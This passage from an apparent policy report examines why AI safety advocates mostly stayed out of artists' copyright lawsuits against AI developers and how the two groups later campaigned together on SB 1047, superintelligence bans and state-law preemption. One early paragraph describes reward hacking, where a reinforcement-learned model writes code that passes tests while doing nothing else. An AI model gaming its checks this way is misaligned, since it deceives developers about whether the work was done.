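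Copyrighted text still matters. Every leading reasoning model started out as a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a weaker starting model would solve fewer problems and so receive fewer rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning also works best where software can check the answer. It is less obviously useful for writing a persuasive essay or judging a legal argument, so a shortage of text would probably weaken those abilities most. This is awkward for safety advocates, because programming and mathematics, which a company needs to speed up its own AI research, are among the easiest abilities to train without anyone's permission.

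### The 2022 worry about reinforcement learning

A commenter on the original LessWrong proposal had anticipated part of this. The commenter argued that models like GPT-3, which learn to predict text, seem fairly harmless, while a system that learns entirely by pursuing rewards seems more dangerous and needs much less data, especially copyrighted data. Restricting data might therefore push developers toward the more dangerous kind of system.

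Another participant thought the first very general AI would probably combine the two, with reinforcement learning on top of a large language model. The first commenter agreed, but still preferred this to something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, because a combined system would at least have learned from human writing. The reply was that timing mattered too, because the combination might arrive sooner if it needed less progress in either method than a pure version would.

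Developers built the combination without any general consent rule, and while American courts were mostly letting them train on books, so a data shortage caused by copyright cannot have been the main reason. They adopted reinforcement learning because it worked and would have done so anyway, which weakens the objection to the artists' lawsuits.

It does not remove the objection entirely. A strict rule on text would have made reinforcement learning more attractive earlier, and developers might have relied on it more heavily, starting from models trained on less human writing. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to earn rewards without doing what the developer wanted, for example by writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. Barnett has also raised the concern that the lost data might include text useful for alignment. But nobody has trained two otherwise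 similar frontier models, one with plentiful text and one with little text and more reinforcement learning, and compared their behavior, so it remains a guess whether a text shortage would produce less benign systems.

### Catching up after a limit ends

A consent rule might also not last. A higher court could reverse the judgment behind it, or a legislature could repeal it. Meanwhile, companies would have kept building data centres and improving their methods, and the old copies of the web would still exist. Developers could use all of this as soon as the rule ended.

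The Chinchilla formula, with its 2022 constants, gives a rough estimate of the jump. If the rule ended immediately, the next model from the developer in the earlier example, which was limited to 140 billion tokens, would improve from a loss of 2.04 to 1.94, a gain of 0.10. If the rule instead lasted two years, while compute grew 25-fold and the supply of text stayed the same, the developer's best model would improve only to 2.01. With as much text as the developer wanted, the same compute would give a loss of about 1.84. Lifting the limit would then produce a gain of 0.17 in the time it takes to train one model.

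Such a sudden gain could be worse for safety than the same gain spread over two years. Researchers study the models that exist, and regulators usually react to problems they have seen. Both would have spent the two years with weak models and then faced a much stronger one with little warning. Other companies could quickly match the stronger model. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, suggests that the cost of reproducing a capability someone has already reached may fall by a factor of as much as 60 each year. A reader who looked at some of the underlying figures calculated a factor of 16 to 26.

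The jump would probably be smaller than in the example. Developers would spend the two years buying licences, writing synthetic data and turning to reinforcement learning, and each of these would bring some of the gain earlier. A settlement that opened a large catalogue to one developer would also make the gain more gradual. The danger is greatest under a strict rule with few licences for sale, which is also the kind of rule that would slow developers most.

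Two years of weaker models would still give safety researchers two more years to work, and some work, such as writing laws or building secure data centres, does not require the newest model. Safety advocates who wanted to use the time this way would have needed a rule that lasted or ended in stages, and an outside funder of a copyright case cannot arrange either.

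## Why few safety advocates backed the artists

Court records and experiments now give reasons to doubt that artists' lawsuits would have slowed AI development much. Safety advocates had almost none of this evidence in 2022 and 2023, when Remmelt Ellen and a few others asked them to help. American judges had not yet ruled on fair use for a generative model, and the Common Pile would not be released for another two years. Writing from the time is therefore a better guide to why most advocates stayed out. Some raised the practical objections about payment, precedent and delay, while others doubted that they belonged on the artists' side at all.

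### Barnett's essay

The fullest argument against an alliance is Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2022, a few weeks before the first artists sued. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Barnett used "neo-luddites" for people like the ArtStation protesters, who opposed AI because it threatened their work. He sympathised with artists who would lose income, but thought nearly free, personalised entertainment was too valuable to give up. He wrote partly for friends who wanted to side with the artists anyway to slow AI down.

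Barnett didn't mind if a safety advocate told artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason." He did object to advocates campaigning for the artists' own policies as better than nothing. He thought this might be mildly dishonest, but he worried more about its consequences.

AI development depends on compute, data and algorithms, and a rule that restricts one leaves developers free to improve the other two. Such a rule would affect what kind of AI they build as well as how soon. Some kinds may be easier to align with the goals people intend. Barnett wanted rules designed to favour those kinds, and he expected the artists' rules to do so only by coincidence. A lesser concern of his was that capability could jump suddenly when a limit ended.

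He feared that a badly aimed rule would be hard to replace. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined that anger about jobs had led a government to hire AI regulators who cared only about employment. Replacing them later with people who worried about extinction would be much harder than hiring such people from the start.

Barnett also thought limits on data could make alignment harder. If Congress allowed commercial models to train only on very permissively licensed work, such as books in the public domain, a company might no longer be able to get the data its alignment researchers needed. He suggested that talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, because copyrights from that time have expired.

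He made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI in less than five years. They might have little choice but to help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which would be "desperate, but sensible". Everyone else would probably get other chances to ask openly for regulation to prevent extinction.

The exception covered some of the people most worried about AI, but they also had the least time to wait for a judgment.

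Barnett was right that other chances would come. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), from the AI policy publication Transformer, lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act among the results of safety advocates' work inside government. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law, so waiting for better rules had its own risks.

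### Replies to Barnett

Several LessWrong users thought Barnett was attacking a position that hardly anyone held, since a safety advocate could support artists on one policy without adopting all their aims. Another user complained that he was discouraging cooperation without explaining when it would be wrong. Barnett answered that he only wanted people to be careful, and changed the title back to "Slightly against". But he said he would not endorse funding the lobbyist that the Concept Art Association was raising money for, and someone replied that donating to the association was not effective. Even people who disputed his general argument could agree with him about the only request for money that artists had made.

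A more constructive commenter proposed judging each policy separately, and listed three that artists might seek:

- no copyright for AI-generated images
- strictly opt-in training data
- labels on AI-generated content

The commenter thought labels were slightly good for safety and was undecided about the other two. An opt-in rule would be a nuisance for developers, but it might encourage companies to assemble and sell good datasets. The commenter thought it was unlikely to harm alignment research, because the most useful data for that was ratings and direct feedback, which were mostly not public. Someone else added that artists were not lobbying to stop OpenAI from using its own customers' conversations. This person argued that a strong limit on data would clearly slow AI progress, while its effect on alignment was speculative.

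Barnett had some support on this point. One commenter thought the best hopes for alignment began with training a model to imitate people, so a model trained on fewer people's writing might learn less of what humans value. The commenter also thought this would be unfair to everyone whose writing developers had to leave out.

Later experiments bear on this only indirectly. The Common Pile includes plenty of modern text, so a model trained on it would not resemble someone from the 1920s. Its models are weak at everyday common sense, which may be more relevant, but nobody has tested whether such gaps affect a model's values. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett leaned, with low confidence, toward thinking that even losing 98 percent of the data would not decide whether alignment succeeded. This weakens the most distinctive part of his case.

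The most careful reply compared three amounts of compute and data. The smallest would let a developer who understood how to design very powerful AI build an unsafe version. Building a safe version would probably take more. Developers who lacked this understanding and scaled up existing methods would probably need more still, and the commenter expected them to produce something unsafe. If this ordering is right, the ideal limit would stop the developers who relied on scaling but leave enough compute and data for a safe design. A much stricter limit would allow more time, but gradually relaxing it would permit unsafe designs before safe ones. The commenter called the overall conclusion uncertain. Nobody knows any of the three amounts, so a safety advocate could not use the comparison to decide whether to support a particular copyright bill.

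A former organiser of climate protests suggested simply asking the artists. Safety advocates could write a good policy, explain to artists' groups how it would solve their problem, and work with those who agreed. Barnett had described what the protesters wanted without reporting that he had asked any of them. The organiser also expected angry people who had lost their jobs to win restrictive laws with or without help. If safety advocates stayed away, those laws would not address the advocates' concerns. A LessWrong user similarly wrote that safety advocates could "almost definitely" not choose which rules governments adopted, and would be lucky to have any say in them.

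Events have mostly supported these two replies. Artists, publishers and studios pursued lawsuits and bills on their own, and their bills mainly address ownership, disclosure and payment. It is less clear whether safety advocates could have changed those bills. An artists' group that wanted an opt-in rule for pictures had no obvious reason to add a provision about frontier models, and adding one might have lost the bill votes.

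### Image generators did not seem dangerous

Few safety advocates thought a program that made pictures could cause a catastrophe. *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute member who discussed consent rules on LessWrong, ranked copyright in AI art below unemployment in importance, and unemployment below the fate of the human race. But the post also gave a reason to pay attention to copyright, which might be one of the first issues to bring AI into politics and could then shape AI policy for years.

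In *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake* (2022), Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic centres to study human extinction, treated the dispute as a question about the future of art. He described the artists' complaint that image generators committed "automated plagiarism" and threatened their income. He illustrated the post with a picture he had made by asking Stable Diffusion for a painting by Greg Rutkowski. This suggests how normal it seemed in September 2022 to use an artist's name this way, even to someone writing about the ethics of it, though one illustration is little evidence of his opinion of the lawsuits that followed.

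A later participant on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more bluntly that almost nobody believed art generators posed an existential risk. They wrote that large AI companies were already negotiating with large copyright owners, and that a consent rule would instead hurt independent research groups such as EleutherAI, which relied on open datasets. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile, so open research can survive on permitted text.

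One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that restrictions on image generators could still slow more dangerous systems by hindering research on models that handle several kinds of media, reducing the income of companies that also did riskier work, and setting precedents for other generative models. The argument about precedent was the strongest, because the claim about copying during training could apply to text as well as pictures. The argument about income was weaker for the artists' first suit, which named only image companies.

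The same commenter thought the worst harm from image generators came from fake sexual images used to harass and blackmail people. Some researchers would go further and make everyday harms a central part of AI safety. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the field should prioritize the future of work, points to companies in gaming, film, interior design and advertising that have begun replacing human artists with AI. Anyone who defined safety this broadly had reason to help artists even without a link to extinction. But most safety advocates in 2022 and 2023 defined it more narrowly.

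### Relations with AI companies

When Ellen published his plan, one commenter opposed it because lawsuits would damage relations with AI companies. The commenter accepted protests and supported asking governments for a moratorium, but thought "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic employees and convince them that safety advocates were acting in bad faith. The commenter thought the suits might be worth the damage if they would prevent a catastrophe, but expected them to be only a minor nuisance.

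Ellen replied that good relations had mainly helped the companies expand. He compared safety advocates unfavourably with animal welfare groups, which publicly criticise companies, draft binding commitments for them to sign and increase the pressure during negotiations. He thought safety advocates who were afraid to upset company leaders had accepted that the leaders held all the power. He added that if safety donors would not help artists enforce existing laws, nobody should expect them to enforce future ones.

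The commenter conceded that the old approach had failed because it relied too much on influence inside the companies. It had made more sense when the movement was small and the public seemed impossible to interest, but now safety advocates needed outside pressure as well. The two still disagreed about lawsuits, but less than they had seemed to at first.

Safety advocates had relationships to lose. Transformer describes an "inside game" in which many worked on safety at leading AI companies, in government or at think tanks. It also reports that safety researchers at the companies persuaded their employers to devote significant compute to alignment. Critics call such work "safetywashing" when it improves a company's reputation while the company keeps building more powerful models. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google dismissed prominent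 members of its AI ethics team and Microsoft dismissed a whole ethics team. It attributes the harms of AI, existential or not, to the companies' power, which would give artists and safety advocates the same opponent.

The concern about relations with companies applied much more to Ellen's plan than to the artists' first lawsuit, because Ellen wanted to sue OpenAI, where some safety advocates worked. Helping Sarah Andersen against Stability AI would have offended fewer advocates, at least until a ruling threatened other developers too. No one who objected publicly made this distinction.

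### Copyright and AI art

Some of the writers whom safety advocates read most had long disliked copyright. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for early and accurate writing about scaling, calls intellectual property a severe infringement of liberty in *Copyright & AI*, justified only by a practical benefit. He starts from the US Constitution, which allows copyright in order to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". He thinks Stable Diffusion should be judged by whether it promotes that progress, however many artists lose commissions. When a model can imitate a famous style, he thinks the artist should have to invent a new one.

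Gwern does not defend every use of copyrighted work. He worries that if AI systems look up and summarise the day's news, readers could skip the newspaper, and the lost income might reduce reporting. But he sees no comparable problem for painters.

Gwern's test is awkward for someone who wants to slow AI down. He counts what researchers learn from generative models as progress, and therefore as a reason to permit them, but a safety advocate might regard some of that progress as the danger. A safety advocate who agrees with him about the purpose of copyright would still have to ask whether a consent rule would make the world safer.

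Eliezer Yudkowsky said he did not care which side had the better legal case, but *Copyright Confrontation #1* quotes him as saying that intellectual property law went wrong when it first allowed exclusive licences instead of compulsory ones. He was talking about intellectual property in general, but a compulsory licence for AI training would deny artists the right to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, thought compulsory licences worked well for music but wanted creators to keep control of their characters and worlds for decades. He was content, for now, to let developers train on his own writing for free, though he would have liked to be paid.

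Opinions varied. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, also on LessWrong, sympathised with illustrators, comic artists and animators, who had no obvious better job to move up to. It called the copyright status of the training data dubious at the very least, and noted that much of this material would count as pirated if an ordinary person downloaded it.

None of the prominent critics of copyright gave their dislike of it as their reason for not helping the artists. Someone who believed that a consent rule would prevent extinction would presumably accept bad copyright law. Dislike of copyright probably mattered more to people who already doubted that the rule would work, since they then had no reason to support it.

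### Compute as an easier target

Many safety advocates who wanted limits on AI preferred to restrict compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why by rating compute, data and algorithms on four properties that make an input easier for governments to control. The table gives the paper's ratings for compute and data, and the last column adds examples from the artists' disputes.

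| Property | Compute | Data | Example from the artists' disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Artists found their pictures only because LAION published its links |
| Someone can keep a developer from using it | High | Medium | A website can block a crawler, but not copies on other sites |
| Governments can measure it | High | Medium | Counting pictures does not show how useful they are |
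| A few suppliers control it | High | Low | The pictures belong to a vast number of separate owners |

Large training runs require tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government can therefore count chips, track them and block sales to some buyers. A chip that one developer is using is also unavailable to everyone else.

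After someone publishes a picture, others can copy it at almost no cost, and removing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" of data. They note that intellectual property rights and contracts work imperfectly, especially across borders, as Getty later found in London. They also worry that restricting information may hold back companies that obey the law while others ignore it.

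Control over compute would also let a government slow AI development directly, and the paper lists changing the overall pace of progress as a possible use. But it warns that this control could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms may let developers do more with fewer chips. The 19 authors did not all agree that the measures they described were desirable. Five worked at OpenAI, which illustrates how closely safety research and AI companies overlapped, although strict limits on compute would have restricted OpenAI too.

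This is a strong argument for starting with compute, but not for ignoring data. Only governments could impose most of the controls in the paper, while artists could already go to court in 2023. Their claims might fail, but no private citizen had a comparable right to sue a company for using too many chips. Campaigners can also ask for action on both compute and data, as did PauseAI, the clearest exception among safety groups.

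The paper came out in February 2024, five months after Ellen's plan, so it cannot have influenced the first replies. But the preference was older than the paper: Barnett had distinguished compute from data in 2022, and by October 2023 the Biden administration was requiring companies to report large computing clusters.

### What donors supported

Large safety donors have said little in public about artists' lawsuits. Ellen reported that the research group Legal Priorities was "almost funded", which suggests that someone considered a grant, but he did not say who turned it down or why.

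Safety advocates trained researchers, wrote policy papers and advised officials. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, concluded in a 2025 report that most AI advocacy had been "insider-focused", according to Transformer. Supporting a lawsuit brought by illustrators would have required different skills and allies.

By September 2025, public campaigns were attracting more support, which worried the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he urged safety donors to distance themselves from attempts to build a mass movement. One of his reasons is relevant to the artists. Politicians respond to public anger because they take it as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If they discover that a few wealthy donors organised it, they can dismiss it, along with any genuine anger on the same subject. He thought 99 senators voted against a federal ban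 on state AI laws partly because the opposition to it looked like a real grassroots revolt.

The Concept Art Association was credible as a voice for artists because its money came from thousands of small donations. A large grant from people who feared that AI would cause human extinction would have let AI companies portray the artists as a front for someone else's cause. The damage would have been worse if the grant had been kept secret and then discovered.

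Leicht was open to donors working with artists, but preferred that they do so through narrow organisations that could honestly speak for one group on one subject, such as artists on copyright. Such groups would be less likely to drift from their aims, and their mistakes would do less harm to safety organisations. Although Leicht was one of the sharpest critics of a broad safety movement, he was more open to working through artists' groups than most of its supporters had been in 2022. But he was writing almost three years after the first suit, and donors' money cannot give a narrow group the members and opinions of its own that make it most convincing.

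### Keeping the coalition neutral on art

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up the question in 2025, after two of its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international ban on superintelligence. In "Keep the Coalition Large," part of the book's online supplement, they respond to people who wanted them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too. Doing so would have given the campaign a simpler message, against AI in general.

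Safety advocates who refused to back the artists did so because they wanted support from people who disagreed about AI art, drones, self-driving cars and the use of AI in schools. A campaign that required everyone to agree on all of these would lose most of its members. Their model was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union considered each other a terrible threat but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons. They encouraged people who cared about other AI issues to work on those separately, and offered to cooperate with anyone who wanted to stop the race to superintelligence.

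This argument is good when a campaign needs a treaty, because the governments that would have to sign it disagree about nearly everything else. It is weaker against private donations. A person could pay for Andersen's expert witness without asking the coalition for approval, and the institute did not object to that. But neutrality ruled out an official alliance in which the institute supported a consent rule and artists supported a ban on superintelligence.

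Other safety advocates feared that artists' concerns would push their own aside. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the movement had long worried that attention to everyday concerns would come at the expense of extinction risk, and might even remove it from legislation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who had moved into AI safety, told Transformer in 2025 that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the situation, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US disagreed and said his group welcomed anyone who supported its proposals, whatever their reasons.

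In another LessWrong discussion, a safety advocate said that part of the difficulty was communication. People who heard about superintelligence tended to picture a better chatbot, and talking about present harms made this misunderstanding more likely. The advocate would have felt differently if safety advocates already had effective, politically realistic policies and needed only more votes. But the measures they thought might work, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight advanced chips, were so radical that people would accept them only if they understood the danger.

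### Did artists want these allies?

Ellen's talks with leaders of creators' groups suggest that some would have accepted help. But the main evidence for this is his own account, and he was trying to raise funds. In their own demands, the groups asked for consent, credit and payment, and neither invited nor rejected safety advocates.

In an appeal quoted in *Copyright Confrontation #1*, Ed Newton-Rex urged employees, founders and investors in the AI industry to take a stand against training without consent, either in public or within their own companies. He did not mention extinction, but a safety researcher at an AI company could have answered him. Karla Ortiz was more wary of people from the industry. She wanted independent experts to help write the rules, and many safety researchers had worked in the industry too recently to qualify.

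Some people in the art world were openly hostile to the movement. ArtReview wrote in *Why Effective Altruists Fear Art* that effective altruism sometimes seemed more like "an intellectual cult" than a philosophical position. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the Serbian artist and scholar Dejan Grba criticizes AI speculation, including the study of existential risk. He attributes bold predictions about AI partly to vague theory and partly to a temptation to exploit the turmoil around the technology. Neither Grba nor the magazine speaks for an artists' group, and neither was discussing an offer to pay for a lawsuit.

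Safety advocates also sometimes put artists off. A reader who sympathised with the artists told Barnett that the word "luddite" suggested an irrational fear of technology, and cited the artist Steven Zapata, who found the label frustrating. The reader had not heard visual artists call for an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work. They wanted developers to ask first, to pay, or both, and they resented that companies treated musicians' work more carefully. An alliance would have had to begin with a more accurate account of what artists wanted. The later joint campaigns suggest that at least some artists were willing to talk.

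### Which explanations have the best evidence

The explanations differ in how directly people stated them and in whether they did so early enough to affect decisions in 2022 and 2023. From the best documented to the least, they are:

1. **Doubt that the artists' rules would reduce the danger.** Barnett argued this before the first suit and specifically declined to endorse funding the artists' lobbyist.
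2. **The low priority of image generators.** Safety advocates stated this directly, and even those who wanted to help artists rarely claimed that the generators themselves were dangerous.
3. **Relations with AI companies.** A commenter gave this as a reason for rejecting Ellen's plan. Ellen said it was a common reaction, but he was a disappointed fundraiser.
4. **A preference for limits on compute.** The preference is very well documented. That it drew support away from the artists is an inference, since nobody had to choose only one.
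5. **A broad coalition and a clear message.** The institute stated its position plainly, but only in 2025. Transformer's report suggests that the fear of being crowded out was older.
6. **Dislike of copyright.** Several influential writers expressed it, but its effect on their decisions is an inference, and other safety advocates sympathised with the artists.
7. **Donors' preference for research and policy work.** This is an inference from what the movement mostly did, because the donors did not publish their reasons.
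8. **Hostility from artists.** A few critics in the art world disliked the movement, but there is no record of an artists' group refusing its help.

Many safety advocates may never have considered the question. This is also an inference, but it fits the limited response to the second LessWrong proposal and to Ellen's request for money.

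## Joint campaigns by artists and safety advocates since 2024

Remmelt Ellen had asked safety advocates to join the artists' fight, but when the two groups began campaigning together in September 2024, it was mostly artists who joined the safety advocates. Few of the campaigns demanded consent for training data, which Ellen's proposal depended on.

| Campaign or bill | Safety demand | Demand about training data |
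|---|---|---|
| Hollywood letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | Safeguards against disasters at the largest developers | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | None |
| Creators Coalition on AI, December 2025 | None among its four priorities | Consent and payment |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The same ban, plus off-switches and outside oversight | A right to delete personal data, but nothing on creative work |
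| Letters against federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Leave states free to pass safety laws | Leave states free to protect artists |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Federal testing for loss of control | Training without permission is not fair use |

### The Hollywood letter on SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and be able to shut a model down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024). The Center for AI Safety supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

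On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They included Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and the leaders of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. Newsom had just signed two bills protecting performers from digital replicas of themselves. The signers thanked him for those bills but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

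The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its industry. The union was tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to a person in touch with the celebrities, one of the signers wrote the letter. Some of the signers suspected that Newsom had signed the replica bills with great fanfare to make it easier to veto "the big one".

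The bill's supporters had different fears. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but backed the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. The commenter who compared artists to a coal plant's neighbours had predicted that people with different fears could cooperate, though in that analogy the environmentalists helped the neighbours.

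Who signed the letter may help explain why it doesn't mention training data. A consent rule based on copyright would let the studio, not the actors, decide whether a film could be used for training. Actors have more to gain from laws about their faces and voices, and they had just won two such laws.

NAVA (2024), the voice actors' association, came closer to a combined demand. Five days before the celebrities' letter, its president and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not to get consent for using it. The center works mainly on fairness and accountability, so it is closer to the AI ethics researchers Ellen had hoped to win over than to the safety advocates.

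Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. By then SB 1047's supporters included more than 180 artists, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors were coordinating with the union closely enough to offer journalists interviews with its leaders through a Center for AI Safety email address. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents.

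### The superintelligence statement and the declaration

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a much stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Nearly 65,000 people signed within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's list of artists who signed includes Kate Bush, Stephen Fry, Grimes, Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, also signed. The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* quote his boasts about Stable Diffusion against the company.

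Gordon-Levitt shared only some of the institute's reasons. In a video quoted in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, he asked why companies could not build separate tools for curing diseases or for national security, and answered that a product that imitates a person makes more money. He worried about children, democracy and "slop", and complained that technology companies were imposing this future "without permission". An illustrator might say the same about scraping, but the statement calls for the public's permission to build a technology and doesn't give any individual a right to refuse.

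The Future of Life Institute also helped promote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a longer list of demands published in March 2026. SAG-AFTRA signed it as an organisation, alongside the institute, Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI. Gordon-Levitt and Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote the creators' statement against unlicensed training, signed as individuals. So did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which stays neutral on AI art.

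Newton-Rex was among the signers, so a sentence on creators' consent would have fit, but none of the 33 principles mentions copyright. The closest would let people delete their personal data from training sets, which might cover a photograph of an illustrator but probably not her illustrations. PauseAI signed too, even though its own policy proposal includes a ban on training with copyrighted material. The preamble does warn of a race to replace people as creators, and one principle would require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. In 2022, a commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay had picked out labels as the artists' demand most likely to help safety.

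The omission may have made the declaration easier to sign. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon to the American Federation of Teachers, and some probably disagree about copyright. One signer, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, founded Creative Commons, which opposes the California training-data bill that the Concept Art Association sponsors.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

The Creators Coalition on AI, which came from the film industry, did put consent first. Gordon-Levitt announced it in December 2025 and credited the idea to Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* describes it as open to YouTubers, podcasters and crew members as well as Hollywood artists. Its supporters included Cate Blanchett, Paul McCartney and Guillermo del Toro.

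PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists the coalition's four priorities:

- transparency, consent and compensation for data and content
- protecting jobs and planning for workers who lose them
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
- preserving human authorship

The list does not include catastrophic risk, and the coalition "isn't against AI outright", according to The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*. Downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* reports that the founders had spent more than six months talking to Hollywood's unions, guilds, agencies and studios. Several of those studios own large catalogues that they could license for training. A news summary, *Creators Unveil Cross-Industry Coalition to Set Rules for Generative AI in Entertainment*, says the organisers wanted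 voluntary industry standards first and kept lawsuits and legislation as options.

The founders clearly knew the safety advocates' arguments. Kwan and Gordon-Levitt had both signed the superintelligence statement two months earlier, and Kwan had produced *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the possible dangers of advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the documentary's trailer prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who studies how AI could escape human control. Kwan and Gordon-Levitt evidently cared about both causes but campaigned for them through different organisations. Keeping the causes separate made sense for a group that hoped to set standards with studios, since a studio can agree to pay for training data without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

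### Federal limits on state AI laws

Artists and safety advocates cooperated most often to oppose federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. More than 140 organisations, including artists' and technology workers' groups, asked House leaders to drop the ban, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*.

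The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 creative organisations in 34 countries, sent the Senate its own letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). A summary in The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) lists public safety, creators' rights and state deepfake laws as reasons for opposing the moratorium.

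On 30 June, over 130 groups wrote to Senate leaders about a compromise that shortened the ban to five years. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobby for AI safety rules, headed the list of signatories with a children's group and a youth group. The Future of Life Institute also signed, as did the Music Artists Coalition, the Music Workers Alliance and the Society of Composers & Lyricists. In this letter, safety groups did argue for artists, warning that the compromise would endanger Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation, but they did not mention training data. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had helped negotiate the compromise, abandoned it that night, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

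Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, objected in a letter to Congress. The groups listed harms ranging from unfair rents to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) separately cited child exploitation and privacy. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill, but on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

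The groups could easily cooperate against a ban on state laws because they only had to agree that states should be free to pass them. An actor might oppose the ban because of deepfakes, and a safety advocate because of biological weapons. The victory also meant that states could still regulate the use of training data, though no group had to promise to support such rules.

A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 gave the two sides more reason to disagree. The Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. Licensed outside auditors would inspect the developers of frontier models. But according to a document from Trahan's office quoted by ArcaMax, the draft would also override AB 2013, the training-data law that NAVA had asked Newsom to sign. It would spare state laws about the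 use of AI models, so deepfake laws would probably survive. State rules on how developers build models, including what they train on, were most at risk.

Safety groups favoured the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, but many of the organisations that had fought the earlier bans did not. In a letter published by Check My Ads, 130 groups called some of the safety provisions legitimate but saw no reason to combine them with limits on the states. The composers who had signed beside the Future of Life Institute a year earlier also joined a letter urging Trahan to reject any deal that overrode state laws, according to the Society of Composers & Lyricists' *SCL Signs onto Letter to Rep. Lori Trahan*. A safety advocate might well give up a law that only requires summaries of training data to get strong federal rules on frontier models,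 but an illustrator would lose the disclosure and get little in return.

### One bill for both causes

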